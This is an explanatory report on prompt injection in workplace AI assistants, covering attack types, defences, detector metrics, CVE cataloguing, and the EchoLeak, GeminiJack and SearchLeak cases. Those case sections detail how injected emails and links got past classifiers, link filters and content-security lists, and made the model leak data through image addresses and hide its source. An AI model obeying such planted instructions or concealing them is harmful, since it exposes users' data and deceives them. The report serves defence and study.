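# Securing prompts in enterprise AI systems against injection and conversational attacks

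## How prompts carry attacks in workplace AI systems

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker places instructions in the model's prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any emails, files or web pages the software has added. The model then acts on the attacker's instructions as if the developer or the user had written them. Companies use such software as assistants, which answer employees' questions from company records, and as agents, which carry out a task by choosing and calling other programs, often over many steps. An attack can make an assistant that only writes text give a wrong answer, and it can make an agent with access to a mailbox forward the contents to a stranger.

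The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published examples of the attack. He modelled the name on SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI, the developer of GPT-3, on 3 May 2022.

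### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant to find out when the caterer will arrive on Friday and add the time to her calendar. Before she types anything, the prompt contains a system prompt, where the developer sets the assistant's task and rules, such as answering questions about work and never sending files to outside addresses. Her question is added after it. Neither text contains the arrival time, so the software searches her mailbox and adds the caterer's latest email to the prompt. This step is called retrieval, though vendors often call it grounding.

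The model now produces a tool call, which is a request to another program. Here the request goes to the calendar and contains the date and time from the email. The software around the model runs the request, and the calendar returns a line confirming the new entry. That line, called the tool output, also goes into the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt and writes the answer that the employee sees.

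Microsoft describes much the same path for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. The user enters a prompt, and Copilot adds material from the organisation's data, sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response. According to Microsoft's help pages, the added material can come from emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and whatever the user attaches. Copilot Chat, a simpler product that cannot fetch company files by itself, follows a similar order. For that product, Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* also lists safety checks and a log of each prompt and response. These are Microsoft's descriptions of its own products, and they give no figures for how well the checks work.

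An agent repeats the middle steps of this path. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses the output to select and call a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. A task with twenty function calls therefore adds twenty pieces of text to the prompt, and the employee who set the task may read none of them.

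### Where outsiders can write

In the catering example, the developer, the employee and the caterer each wrote part of the prompt. The caterer works for neither of the others, and anyone who knew the employee's address could have sent an email that the same search would find.

Microsoft (2025) names the main entry points: web pages the user wants summarised, emails to the user, shared documents, and data returned by tools. Even a plain text file can carry the attack. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea that an attacker could reach a model through such material without using the system. They distinguished text that waits on a public page until a search retrieves it from text that the attacker sends, for example by email. In their tests on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, instructions on a web page affected the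 model even when human visitors could not see them.

A job applicant could attack a recruiter's AI system by hiding instructions in a CV. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a hypothetical system that instructs a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text that directs the system to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter does not see this text, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV. The candidate does not need an account on the system, because any applicant can submit a document.

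The CV is hypothetical, but outsiders do write into prompts. In 2026 Microsoft identified more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, all behind website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button attempts to store an instruction in the assistant's memory to recommend the company later or treat it as a trusted source. The figures count attempts and don't measure how often they succeed, but they show that the outsider may be an ordinary business looking for promotion.

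Access controls limit the damage from injected instructions but do not prevent the attack. Microsoft restricts Copilot to data that the signed-in user may already see, which stops an employee from using it to read a colleague's files. However, an injected instruction works with the permissions of the person whose assistant reads it. According to Microsoft, the two main results are leaks of that person's data and actions the person never intended, such as sending colleagues fraudulent links from a genuine account. Many injected instructions do neither. Microsoft counts a case as a vulnerability only if it affects security, so a biased summary of a soup menu would probably not qualify.

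### One sequence of tokens

Software joins the system prompt, the question and the email end to end and divides the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model therefore receives a single sequence rather than separate objects. OpenAI, for example, gives developers a program that puts a conversation's messages into a set format and turns them into tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next.

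A formal version of the problem appears in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026). Let *s* be the developer's trusted text and *u* the untrusted text that follows. The input is the two joined together, *x* = *s*‖*u*. A single function *E*, the embedding, turns every token into a vector, so the model receives

*E*(*s*‖*u*) = (*E*(*x*₁), *E*(*x*₂), …, *E*(*x*ₙ)).

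*E* gives a word in the caterer's email the same vector as it gives that word in the system prompt, and nothing attached to the vector records who wrote it. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for each possible action, including tool calls. Any token in the sequence can therefore make a tool call more or less likely, whoever put it there. David C writes that inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only a next token.

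Developers put role tags around each part of the prompt to show whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some roles priority over others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent these roles internally and found that a text's style affects this representation more than its tag does. As a result, models give text that sounds like a user's request a user's authority, even when it comes from a web page. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Models often do ignore instructions in the wrong place, but not every time, and an attacker can try again.

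Some researchers want to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of all tokens that count as data, so a word has a different vector in a document than in an instruction. Its experiments used pretrained models that had not received the instruction and safety training given to commercial assistants. The design also depends on the surrounding software to label the data correctly. The different vectors give the model a clearer signal to learn from, but they don't guarantee that it will never act on a sentence in a document.

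David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and that they should limit what a misled model can do. He quotes with approval a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is attractive, but applied strictly it would block half of what the employee asked for, because the assistant could not write in her calendar once the caterer's email is in the prompt.

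### The kinds of attack and who carries them out

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack to make the model depart from the developer's instructions. The attacker is an employee or, if the company has a public chatbot, a customer. In a harmless example, an employee gets an assistant that is only allowed to discuss lunch orders to write a limerick.

An indirect prompt injection sits in content that the model reads later, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system. The attacker is usually an outsider, though a colleague could plant one in a shared document. A caterer might hide a line in an email that leads assistants to call its soup the best in town. NIST points out that the user is often the victim of an indirect attack, whereas in a direct attack the user is the attacker.

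Greshake and colleagues describe an attack that falls between these two categories, in which attackers trick people into copying a text and pasting it into a chatbot. The user enters the text directly, but an outsider wrote it. A company that investigates will find the attack logged under the name of the employee who pasted it.

Jailbreaking targets the model's safety training, which leads it to refuse certain requests whatever the developer's instructions are. For example, a user might present a request as a scene in a play to get a rude joke that the model would otherwise refuse to write. The attacker is normally the user, who may be an employee or a customer. Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Willison (2024) insists that the two are different, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, which is that prompt injection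 requires a developer's trusted text to be joined to someone else's untrusted text. NIST classifies jailbreaking as an attack by the user but adds that an indirect injection can also carry a jailbreak. Willison's distinction helps a company assign responsibility, because the model's supplier trains the refusals and the application's developer decides what text goes into the prompt.

A conversational attack is spread over several messages and may use, for example, a false identity or a gradual change of subject. A customer might tell a bakery's chatbot that he is the new manager, chat about bread for a while, and then ask for tomorrow's unannounced special. Employees can attack an internal assistant the same way. NIST cites a published attack called Crescendo, in which the attacker sends messages that look benign and adapts each one to the model's last answer. Its inventors later automated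 it with a second model. A check that examines one message at a time may miss such attacks.

Malicious chaining combines requests or tool calls that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. For example, an agent might look up who is on holiday, put the names in a list, and post the list on the company's public website. Employees and customers can build such a chain from separate requests, and an outsider can start one through an indirect injection. Attackers can freely combine the attacks in this section, so describing a real incident may take two or three of their names.

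### Three defences, by what they inspect and when

Input filters inspect text before the model reads it. *Prompt Security in Enterprise AI* (Bali, 2026), written for the security company Darktrace, describes filters that look for known jailbreak patterns, hostile language and ambiguous instructions. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) trained on known injection techniques. In July 2026 Microsoft also announced a preview of a filter that isolates emails containing malicious AI instructions before they are delivered. In the catering example, such a filter would examine the email before the assistant's search could find it. David C warns against filters that only search for forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

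Behavioural analytics compares current activity with a record of normal activity and flags departures from it. It depends on telemetry, the records a system sends to the security team, such as prompts, tool calls and network connections. David C recommends that companies log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, and that they investigate failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If the catering assistant has written only calendar entries for six months and then emails an attachment to an unfamiliar address, the change shows up even if every sentence in the prompt looked innocent. Bali similarly notes that a normal, low-risk prompt can still end in a high-risk action, which watching prompts alone could miss. The method's weakness is that legitimate work changes too, and a new project can look as strange as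 an attack.

Real-time blocking stops a prompt, an answer or a tool call before it takes effect. A filter that removes what it flags does this at the earliest possible point, but blocking at later points matters more for agents. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends that developers check whether an agent has drifted from its intended plan, and that they assess sequences of tool calls and block risky ones, which addresses malicious chaining. It also recommends having a human available to approve risky actions.

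How reliable a block is depends heavily on what triggers it. Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A classifier that screens emails is probabilistic. A rule in the mail program that refuses all outside addresses is deterministic. It holds whatever the model produces, but it also blocks every legitimate message to a customer.

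### Measuring a detector

Vendors often describe what their filters and monitoring tools look for but not how often those tools are right. Three measures can be used to assess this. The counts below are invented, for a detector that checks 10,000 emails, 100 of which contain an attack.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
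| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, 90 out of 288, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the alarms in this example are for harmless email, even though the other two rates look good. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 9,900 of these emails and score 99%.

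Precision depends on how common attacks are. If *p* is the share of items that contain an attack, then

precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With one attack in every thousand emails instead of one in a hundred, the same detector's precision falls to about 4%, so the security team would open some 23 alarms to find one attack. To reach a precision of 90% at the original one in a hundred, the detector would have to bring its false-positive rate down from 2% to about 0.1%. A vendor's test on a collection in which half the items are attacks says little about precision in a real mailbox.

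False positives are a bigger problem for agents because a single task can involve many checks. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless tool outputs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with twenty tool outputs is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the detector blocked everything it flagged, it would interrupt about a third of harmless tasks of that length.

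## EchoLeak: an email that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee. The employee did not have to click anything. Copilot already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for links and a limit on outside images, but the researchers who discovered the flaw got past each of them.

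### From report to publication

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, spent about three months working out how Copilot functions internally. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, considered the five-month process very long for a flaw of this kind. He thought this was partly because the problem was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

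Microsoft made the final repair in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025, after waiting for the repair. Microsoft's entry for the flaw appeared the same day in the public catalogue of product flaws as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

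Nobody has reported malicious use of EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed it to act before the flaw affected customers, and Aim knew of no victims either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft runs the servers and is in the best position to know, but it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it looked for past attacks.

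*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the fullest account of the flaw. Itay Ravia leads the group that found it, which is now part of the security company Cato. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study from George Washington University, based only on published material, with no experiments.

### How the data got out

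The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. The email stayed in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant. Copilot then added part of the email to the prompt, along with any internal documents its search had found.

An attacker cannot know what the employee will ask. Search software of this kind often turns each passage of text into a vector and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A short email about one subject would be close to only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with passages on many everyday workplace subjects. They did not know how Copilot's own search worked. In their demonstration, it retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia does not say how often.

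The researchers call the attack "zero-click" in the narrow sense that the employee had to do nothing more than use Copilot for normal work. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's account the employee's question triggers the retrieval.

Once the passage was in the prompt, the model treated it as a request and picked out the most sensitive information available. According to Ravia, that could be anything in the prompt, including the conversation so far, the emails and files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An employee who had asked about parking would probably have exposed less than one who had asked about a planned acquisition.

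Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attack got data out of the company through web addresses in Copilot's answers. The model wrote the sensitive information into an address that led to the attacker's server. In the researchers' first version, the address was a link that the employee had to click. The later version used an image address, which the browser requested automatically to display the image, so the attacker received the data as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

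### Why each safeguard failed

Microsoft's classifier was meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the email as if its requests were for the human recipient, with no mention of AI. Office emails often ask people to find and pass on information, so little in the text set it apart from ordinary mail. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections, which developers need to train such classifiers, are scarce. He considers an email like this one inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. The case doesn't show what share of other attacks the classifier caught.

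Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, so that an employee could not click on one and send data to a stranger. However, the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link in the formatting language Copilot used, while the program that displayed the answers accepted others. The filter also missed images written in less common ways.

The next obstacle was the website's content security policy, a list of the places from which the browser may load images and other material for a page. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to load the image. However, the list included many Microsoft domains, and some services on those domains would fetch material from any address they received. The researchers first used a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's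 site. They then found a service in Microsoft Teams that required no action from the employee. The browser sent the data to Microsoft's server, as the policy allowed, and the server passed it on to the attacker.

Copilot names its sources, which could still have led the employee to the suspicious email. The researchers included a request not to mention the email, and the model complied.

The link filter and the list of domains were both deterministic defences. The filter removed every link in the form it recognised, and the browser loaded images only from approved domains. But they guaranteed protection only in the cases their designers had thought of.

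Several safeguards in a row also protect less than a simple calculation suggests when an attacker can study the product. If three safeguards each missed one attack in ten, independently and at random, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But once the researchers had found a form of link that the filter ignored, they could use it every time and turn to the next obstacle. Reddy and Gujral write that the safeguards failed under "modest adversarial pressure". That seems unfair to Microsoft, since specialists had spent three months on the product, though a criminal group could do the same.

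Customers could do little about any of this. To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator's setting and no behaviour by users would have prevented the attack.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim's publication, Willison's (2025) *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an AI system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Copilot had all three, since it could read company files, it read email from strangers, and its answers could make a browser contact a server. EchoLeak would not have worked if any one of these had been missing.

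Willison did not think the attack was especially new. He lists 14 earlier cases of data theft by this route, the first in ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia claims only that EchoLeak was the first to avoid two restrictions. He argues that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or let the attacker take only certain data.

Removing access to private data would reduce Copilot's usefulness the most, because an assistant that can't read company files can't answer questions about them. Microsoft points out that customers can restrict some of this access by putting sensitivity labels on files and stopping Copilot from summarising those with certain labels. But people entitled to read a labelled salary file then lose Copilot's help with it, and an attack could still reach every unlabelled file.

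Removing untrusted content looks easier, and Reddy and Gujral recommend a version of it. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default, use outside material only when the user asked for it, and never combine the two in one answer. The employee in the catering example could still ask what the caterer's email said, but not whether the caterer's price fits the department's budget, because that requires an outside email and an internal file in the same prompt. Such comparisons are a large part of why people want an office assistant. Keeping track of which material came from outside is also hard. If an employee saves a supplier's document in a shared folder, software that classifies documents only by folder will treat the supplier's text as internal.

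Blocking the route by which data could leave Copilot would have been the least disruptive fix. Copilot's answers would lose images from other websites and clickable links to those sites, but employees could still read all the text. Willison observes that vendors almost always fix these flaws this way. Microsoft says it did so after another researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a leak through images, and that it also looks for variants of reported flaws.

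Reddy and Gujral's comparison of defences supports the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence. Their table marks which of eight defences they expect to stop each step of the attack. In it, a strict list of permitted image sources stops the automatic leak, but marking outside text or preferring internal sources does not. Their text contradicts this by presenting the last two measures as able to block EchoLeak. They also refer to "our tests" at one point but say elsewhere that they carried out none, so the table is best read as their reasoning about the attack.

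Blocking the routes by which data can leave has two limits. The injected instruction still reaches the model, so an outsider could still make Copilot give an employee false information. The method also suits an assistant that only writes answers much better than an agent that sends emails or updates customer records, because the actions the company wants from the agent can themselves send data out. For some such actions, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes the product less convenient. Willison worries more about people who combine tools from different suppliers, because any tool that can load an image or contact a website may open a new route, and no single vendor can block them all.

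A system could also keep all three capabilities but restrict how they combine. Microsoft is researching such a system, called FIDES, which uses information-flow control to track where data came from and limit where it may go. Under such a rule, an agent could still read a stranger's email, but afterward it could not freely send messages. This resembles the privilege-dropping rule that David C endorses, and it hinders ordinary work in the same way.

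### GeminiJack and SearchLeak

Researchers have since disclosed two similar flaws in workplace assistants. The security company Noma found GeminiJack in Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search in June 2025 and published it on 8 December 2025. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes the method. An attacker placed instructions in an email, calendar invitation or shared document. When an employee's routine search retrieved this material, Gemini ran both the employee's search and the attacker's, which might be for all emails from the sales department. It then put the results into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent them to the attacker.

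Google resolved the problem by November 2025 but has not disclosed how. In its announcement, Noma said the fix addressed the underlying confusion between instructions and content, which would be a much bigger achievement than blocking one route for extracting data. The claim is hard to assess because Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Noma does not know what Google changed.

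SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a separate flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A different company, Varonis, found it and published *SearchLeak* (2026) on 15 June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public. The attacker sent an employee a link to Microsoft's own website. Copilot's search page treated text in the link as a prompt and acted on it as soon as the employee clicked. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and wrote what it found, such as the subject line of an email with a login code, into the address of an image.

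Microsoft also had a safeguard against this, which converted page code in Copilot's answers into plain text so that the browser would not load anything. But the conversion ran only after Copilot had finished the answer, and the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it. The browser had therefore requested the image before the conversion ran. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address.

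Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5, and records no exploitation. Microsoft has fixed it.

| | EchoLeak | GeminiJack | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Finder | Aim Labs | Noma | Varonis |
| Where the instructions were | An email | An email, invitation or shared document | A link to Microsoft's website |
| What the employee did | Asked Copilot a question | Made a routine search | Clicked the link |
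| What could leak | Data already in the prompt | Results of a search the attacker chose | Results of a search the attacker chose |
| How the data left | Image address, through Teams | Image address | Image address, through Bing |

All three attacks used the employee's own access to company data and sent the data out in the address of an image. In the two Copilot attacks, the browser contacted a permitted Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in June 2025. Microsoft wrote about its search for variants the following month, and Varonis still found a working one the next year. Vendors can quickly close a route for data to leave once they know of it, but finding every such route in a large product is much harder.

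EchoLeak and SearchLeak differ mainly in how the instructions reached Copilot. Keeping outside emails and documents out of Copilot's prompts would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak, because SearchLeak's hostile text came in through the search box. A log may show that text as the employee's own search, just as it may attribute an attack to a user whom an outsider tricked into pasting it. With SearchLeak, a careful employee also had one chance to avoid the attack, but only by distrusting a genuine Microsoft address.

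### What a security team could have seen

In the EchoLeak case, an investigator who started with the employee would have found very little. The employee had asked an ordinary question and received an answer, perhaps with what looked like a broken image. The security team received no alert because the classifier did not flag the email. Behavioural analytics would not have flagged anything either, because the employee's behaviour had not changed.

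The company's network records would not have helped much. In Ravia's account, the employee's browser contacted a Teams address, which is routine in many offices. The connection to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's side, where the company's equipment could not detect it.

Records of Copilot's work would have been more useful, depending on how much they contained. A log of questions alone would contain no trace of the attack. A log that also listed the retrieved material would include an email from an unknown sender that the answer did not cite, but this is a weak clue because a search often returns passages that an answer doesn't use. The full text of the answer would be the best evidence, because it contained an image address with a second, outside address and the company's data inside it. A security team could write a rule to flag such addresses. Few teams would have known to look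 for them before June 2025, but a team that had kept the full answers could have searched them once Aim published its findings.

A log that keeps full answers becomes another copy of the company's most sensitive information, which makes it a tempting target for attackers. Reddy and Gujral still recommend that companies record prompts, sources and outgoing connections, while protecting employees' privacy.

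Ravia suggests looking for the attack earlier. He considers the clearest warning sign to be that an outside email contained instructions about data beyond the email itself. He calls this an "LLM scope violation" and argues that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence, as happened with certain memory errors in older software. In a commentary on Ravia's report, Willison (2025) replies that the pattern needs no separate name because prompt injection has always worked this way. The disagreement matters commercially because Aim sells a guardrail based on the idea. Ravia gives no figures for how many attacks it catches. Willison distrusts such products and considers even a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web application security.

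SearchLeak left a clearer trace because the attacker's text was in the link. Varonis advises security teams to watch for Copilot search links that contain page code or instructions to put data into image addresses. The Next Web notes that ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag the SearchLeak link because it led to a legitimate Microsoft domain. Varonis also advises employees to report any Copilot search of their email that they didn't request. In this attack, they might have briefly noticed one.

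For GeminiJack, Levi recommends inspecting everything that enters the prompt, including retrieved documents and tool outputs. Another possibility is to compare the assistant's actions with the user's intent. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for agents now does this for each proposed tool call before it runs. If an employee asked about holiday rules and Gemini began to search the sales department's emails, such a check could detect the mismatch. It would probably have missed EchoLeak, because Copilot made no suspicious tool call and the data left in the text of the answer.

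## Why prompt injection fits poorly into the CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known flaw in a product its own identifier, so that suppliers, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same one. It works best for a flaw that exists in certain versions of a product and is gone from the next. Some prompt injection flaws fit that description, but the weakness behind them is not confined to particular versions. EchoLeak has a CVE identifier, but its record, as GCVE reproduces it, lists no version number, and Microsoft's customers had nothing to install.

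### What a CVE record contains

Organisations known as CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers and write the records. Many are suppliers, such as Microsoft and IBM, that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require a record to name at least one product that has or may have the flaw, give the flaw's type or cause, describe it in prose and link to a public source. A record should also identify any fixed versions, but authorities should assign an identifier even if no fix exists. The rules do not require a severity score, but records usually have one.

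The type normally comes from a companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CWE entry describes a kind of mistake, such as a missing permission check, while a CVE record describes one occurrence in a particular product. The score normally comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which converts answers to fixed questions into a number from 0 to 10. The questions include whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether they need an account, and how badly the attack exposes data, alters it or makes the system unavailable.

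Companies use CVE records to find and repair flawed software. A scanner compares the names and versions of installed programs with the catalogue and lists the matches. The security team decides which are urgent, installs the fixed versions and scans again. At a July forum, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flaw to the products that contain it. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable also pointed out that a record shows that a flaw exists but not whether to fix it first. Teams have many records to sort through. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the catalogue gained 48,171 records in 2025, and one forecast for 2026 is about 70,000.

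### A missing check, from discovery to patch

Lavish is a web page editor that works with an AI agent. It runs a small server on the user's computer that accepts requests from other programs through an API (application programming interface). Before version 0.1.43, the server did not check who was sending a request, so a website the user visited could send requests to it and read files from the computer.

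GitHub assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-102344 in November 2026 and published the record, which lists the product, the affected versions and several types of mistake, including CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function. The severity score is 8.1. An attacker can read and alter data over the network without an account, but only after the user visits the attacker's website. A company whose scanner finds version 0.1.42 on a laptop installs 0.1.43. A tester can then confirm the fix by sending the old request again and checking that the server refuses it.

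The record also lists CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection, because an attacker could use the unprotected server to put text into the agent's prompt. The missing check was an ordinary mistake with an ordinary fix, but the fix only blocks attacks through the server. If the user asks the agent to work on a page that a stranger wrote, the stranger's text still goes into the prompt.

### The same steps for prompt injection

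The table sets the Lavish flaw beside an office assistant that reads email, like the one that looked up the caterer's arrival time.

| Step | Missing check in Lavish | Prompt injection in an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | The same request works every time | The same text may work once and fail the next time |
| Name the product | The Lavish server | The application, the model or a connected tool |
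| List the versions | Everything before 0.1.43 | Behaviour can change with the model or settings while the version stays the same |
| Score the severity | The server's reach is known | The harm depends on the data and tools each customer connects |
| Scan for it | Compare version numbers | Version numbers reveal only the cases that someone has catalogued |
| Repair it | Add the check | Close known routes and limit what the assistant can do |
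| Confirm the repair | Send the request again | Repeat the test many times, and again after each change of model |

It is hard to confirm that a prompt injection flaw has been fixed, because an attack may succeed only some of the time. If a hostile text succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a repaired assistant still follows the text once in a hundred attempts, five tests would all miss the flaw 95% of the time, and a hundred tests would all miss it 37% of the time. A tester would need 299 clean results to bring that chance below 5%, and those results would cover only one wording of one attack.

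Severity scores are also less consistent. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to GCVE. They agreed on how easy the attack was, but Microsoft judged that its effects reached beyond Copilot and that it let the attacker alter some data. Experts disagree about ordinary flaws too, but flaws in an assistant are harder to score because what the assistant can reach differs between customers.

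Many assistants will never have a CVE record. Under the CVE Program's rules, authorities should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. The catalogue will therefore not list prompt injection flaws in an agent that a company builds for its own staff, however easily an email can exploit them.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

David C of the NCSC argues that security teams are wrong to think of prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to many databases. A careless developer of a staff directory might insert whatever a visitor types in the search box directly into an SQL command. A search for O'Brien may then fail, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker who exploits the same mistake may be able to copy or change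 the entire database.

A parameterised query prevents this mistake. The developer sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before filling the slot, so it can only compare the text with the names in the directory. Nobody has to recognise an attack or keep a list of suspicious phrases, and names with apostrophes, such as O'Brien, still work.

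This fix is possible because a database handles commands and data differently, and engineers can enforce the difference. David C applies the same reasoning to other old flaws in which a computer runs data as instructions. A language model has no separate slot for data, because everything in its prompt forms a single sequence. In his view, detecting injected text, training models to give instructions priority and marking which parts are data all impose a distinction that the technology lacks.

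He worries about what people will build if they expect a fix. By his account, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins followed before better defaults made the flaw rare. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and he fears a similar wave of break-ins, which may be harder to end because prompt injection may have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

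### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and lets that person misuse it. For example, a company's print service may have access to every file on a server so that it can print them. If an employee who is not allowed to open the salary list asks the service to print it, and the service checks only its own permission, it will print the list for her.

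The usual fix is to check whether the requester has permission. This works for the print service because each request comes from one identifiable account.

An office assistant is in a similar position when it uses an employee's permissions while reading a stranger's email. But its requests have no single author, because the model computes each tool call from the whole prompt. The program that receives the call can check whether the employee may open the salary list, but it cannot determine whether her question or the stranger's email led to the call. If she works in payroll, the check passes either way. Systems such as Microsoft's FIDES try to supply the missing information about where a call came from.

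Because the confusion will remain, David C advises designers to imagine an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call. Such an attacker could only create false appointments through an assistant limited to writing calendar entries, but the harm may be intolerable if the assistant can pay invoices. In that case, he accepts that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

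### CWE-1427 and its 32 records

*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (CWE-1427) is the Common Weakness Enumeration's type for prompt injection. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model confuse users' input with the developer's directions. The term "neutralization" comes from older injection flaws, where a program makes special characters harmless before passing them on. The entry is classified under CWE-77, the type for command injection, so it relies on the comparison that David C considers dangerous.

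The definition places the fault in how the developer constructs the prompt. But according to the same entry, a model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones, so better construction helps only up to a point. The recommended measures are modest and include separating users' text from the developer's to "reduce the chance of model confusion" and adding outside programs that monitor the model's output. Testers should run the same test several times and repeat it whenever the model changes.

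The entry's guidance for people who file CVE records narrows the type further, to flaws that involve neutralisation while the prompt is being built. A different type may be correct if the main problem is jailbreaking, accidental inclusion of sensitive information, or the use of third-party sources that the developer should not have trusted. The guidance gives indirect prompt injection as a possible example of untrusted sources but names no alternative type. Indirect prompt injection, the attack most relevant to an assistant that reads email, may therefore belong somewhere else in the list.

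In early December 2026, 32 CVE records carried CWE-1427. The people who file them apply the guidance inconsistently. Records for two agent programs, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, have "Indirect Prompt Injection" in their titles and list only CWE-1427, while a record for DeepSeek-Reasonix also lists CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

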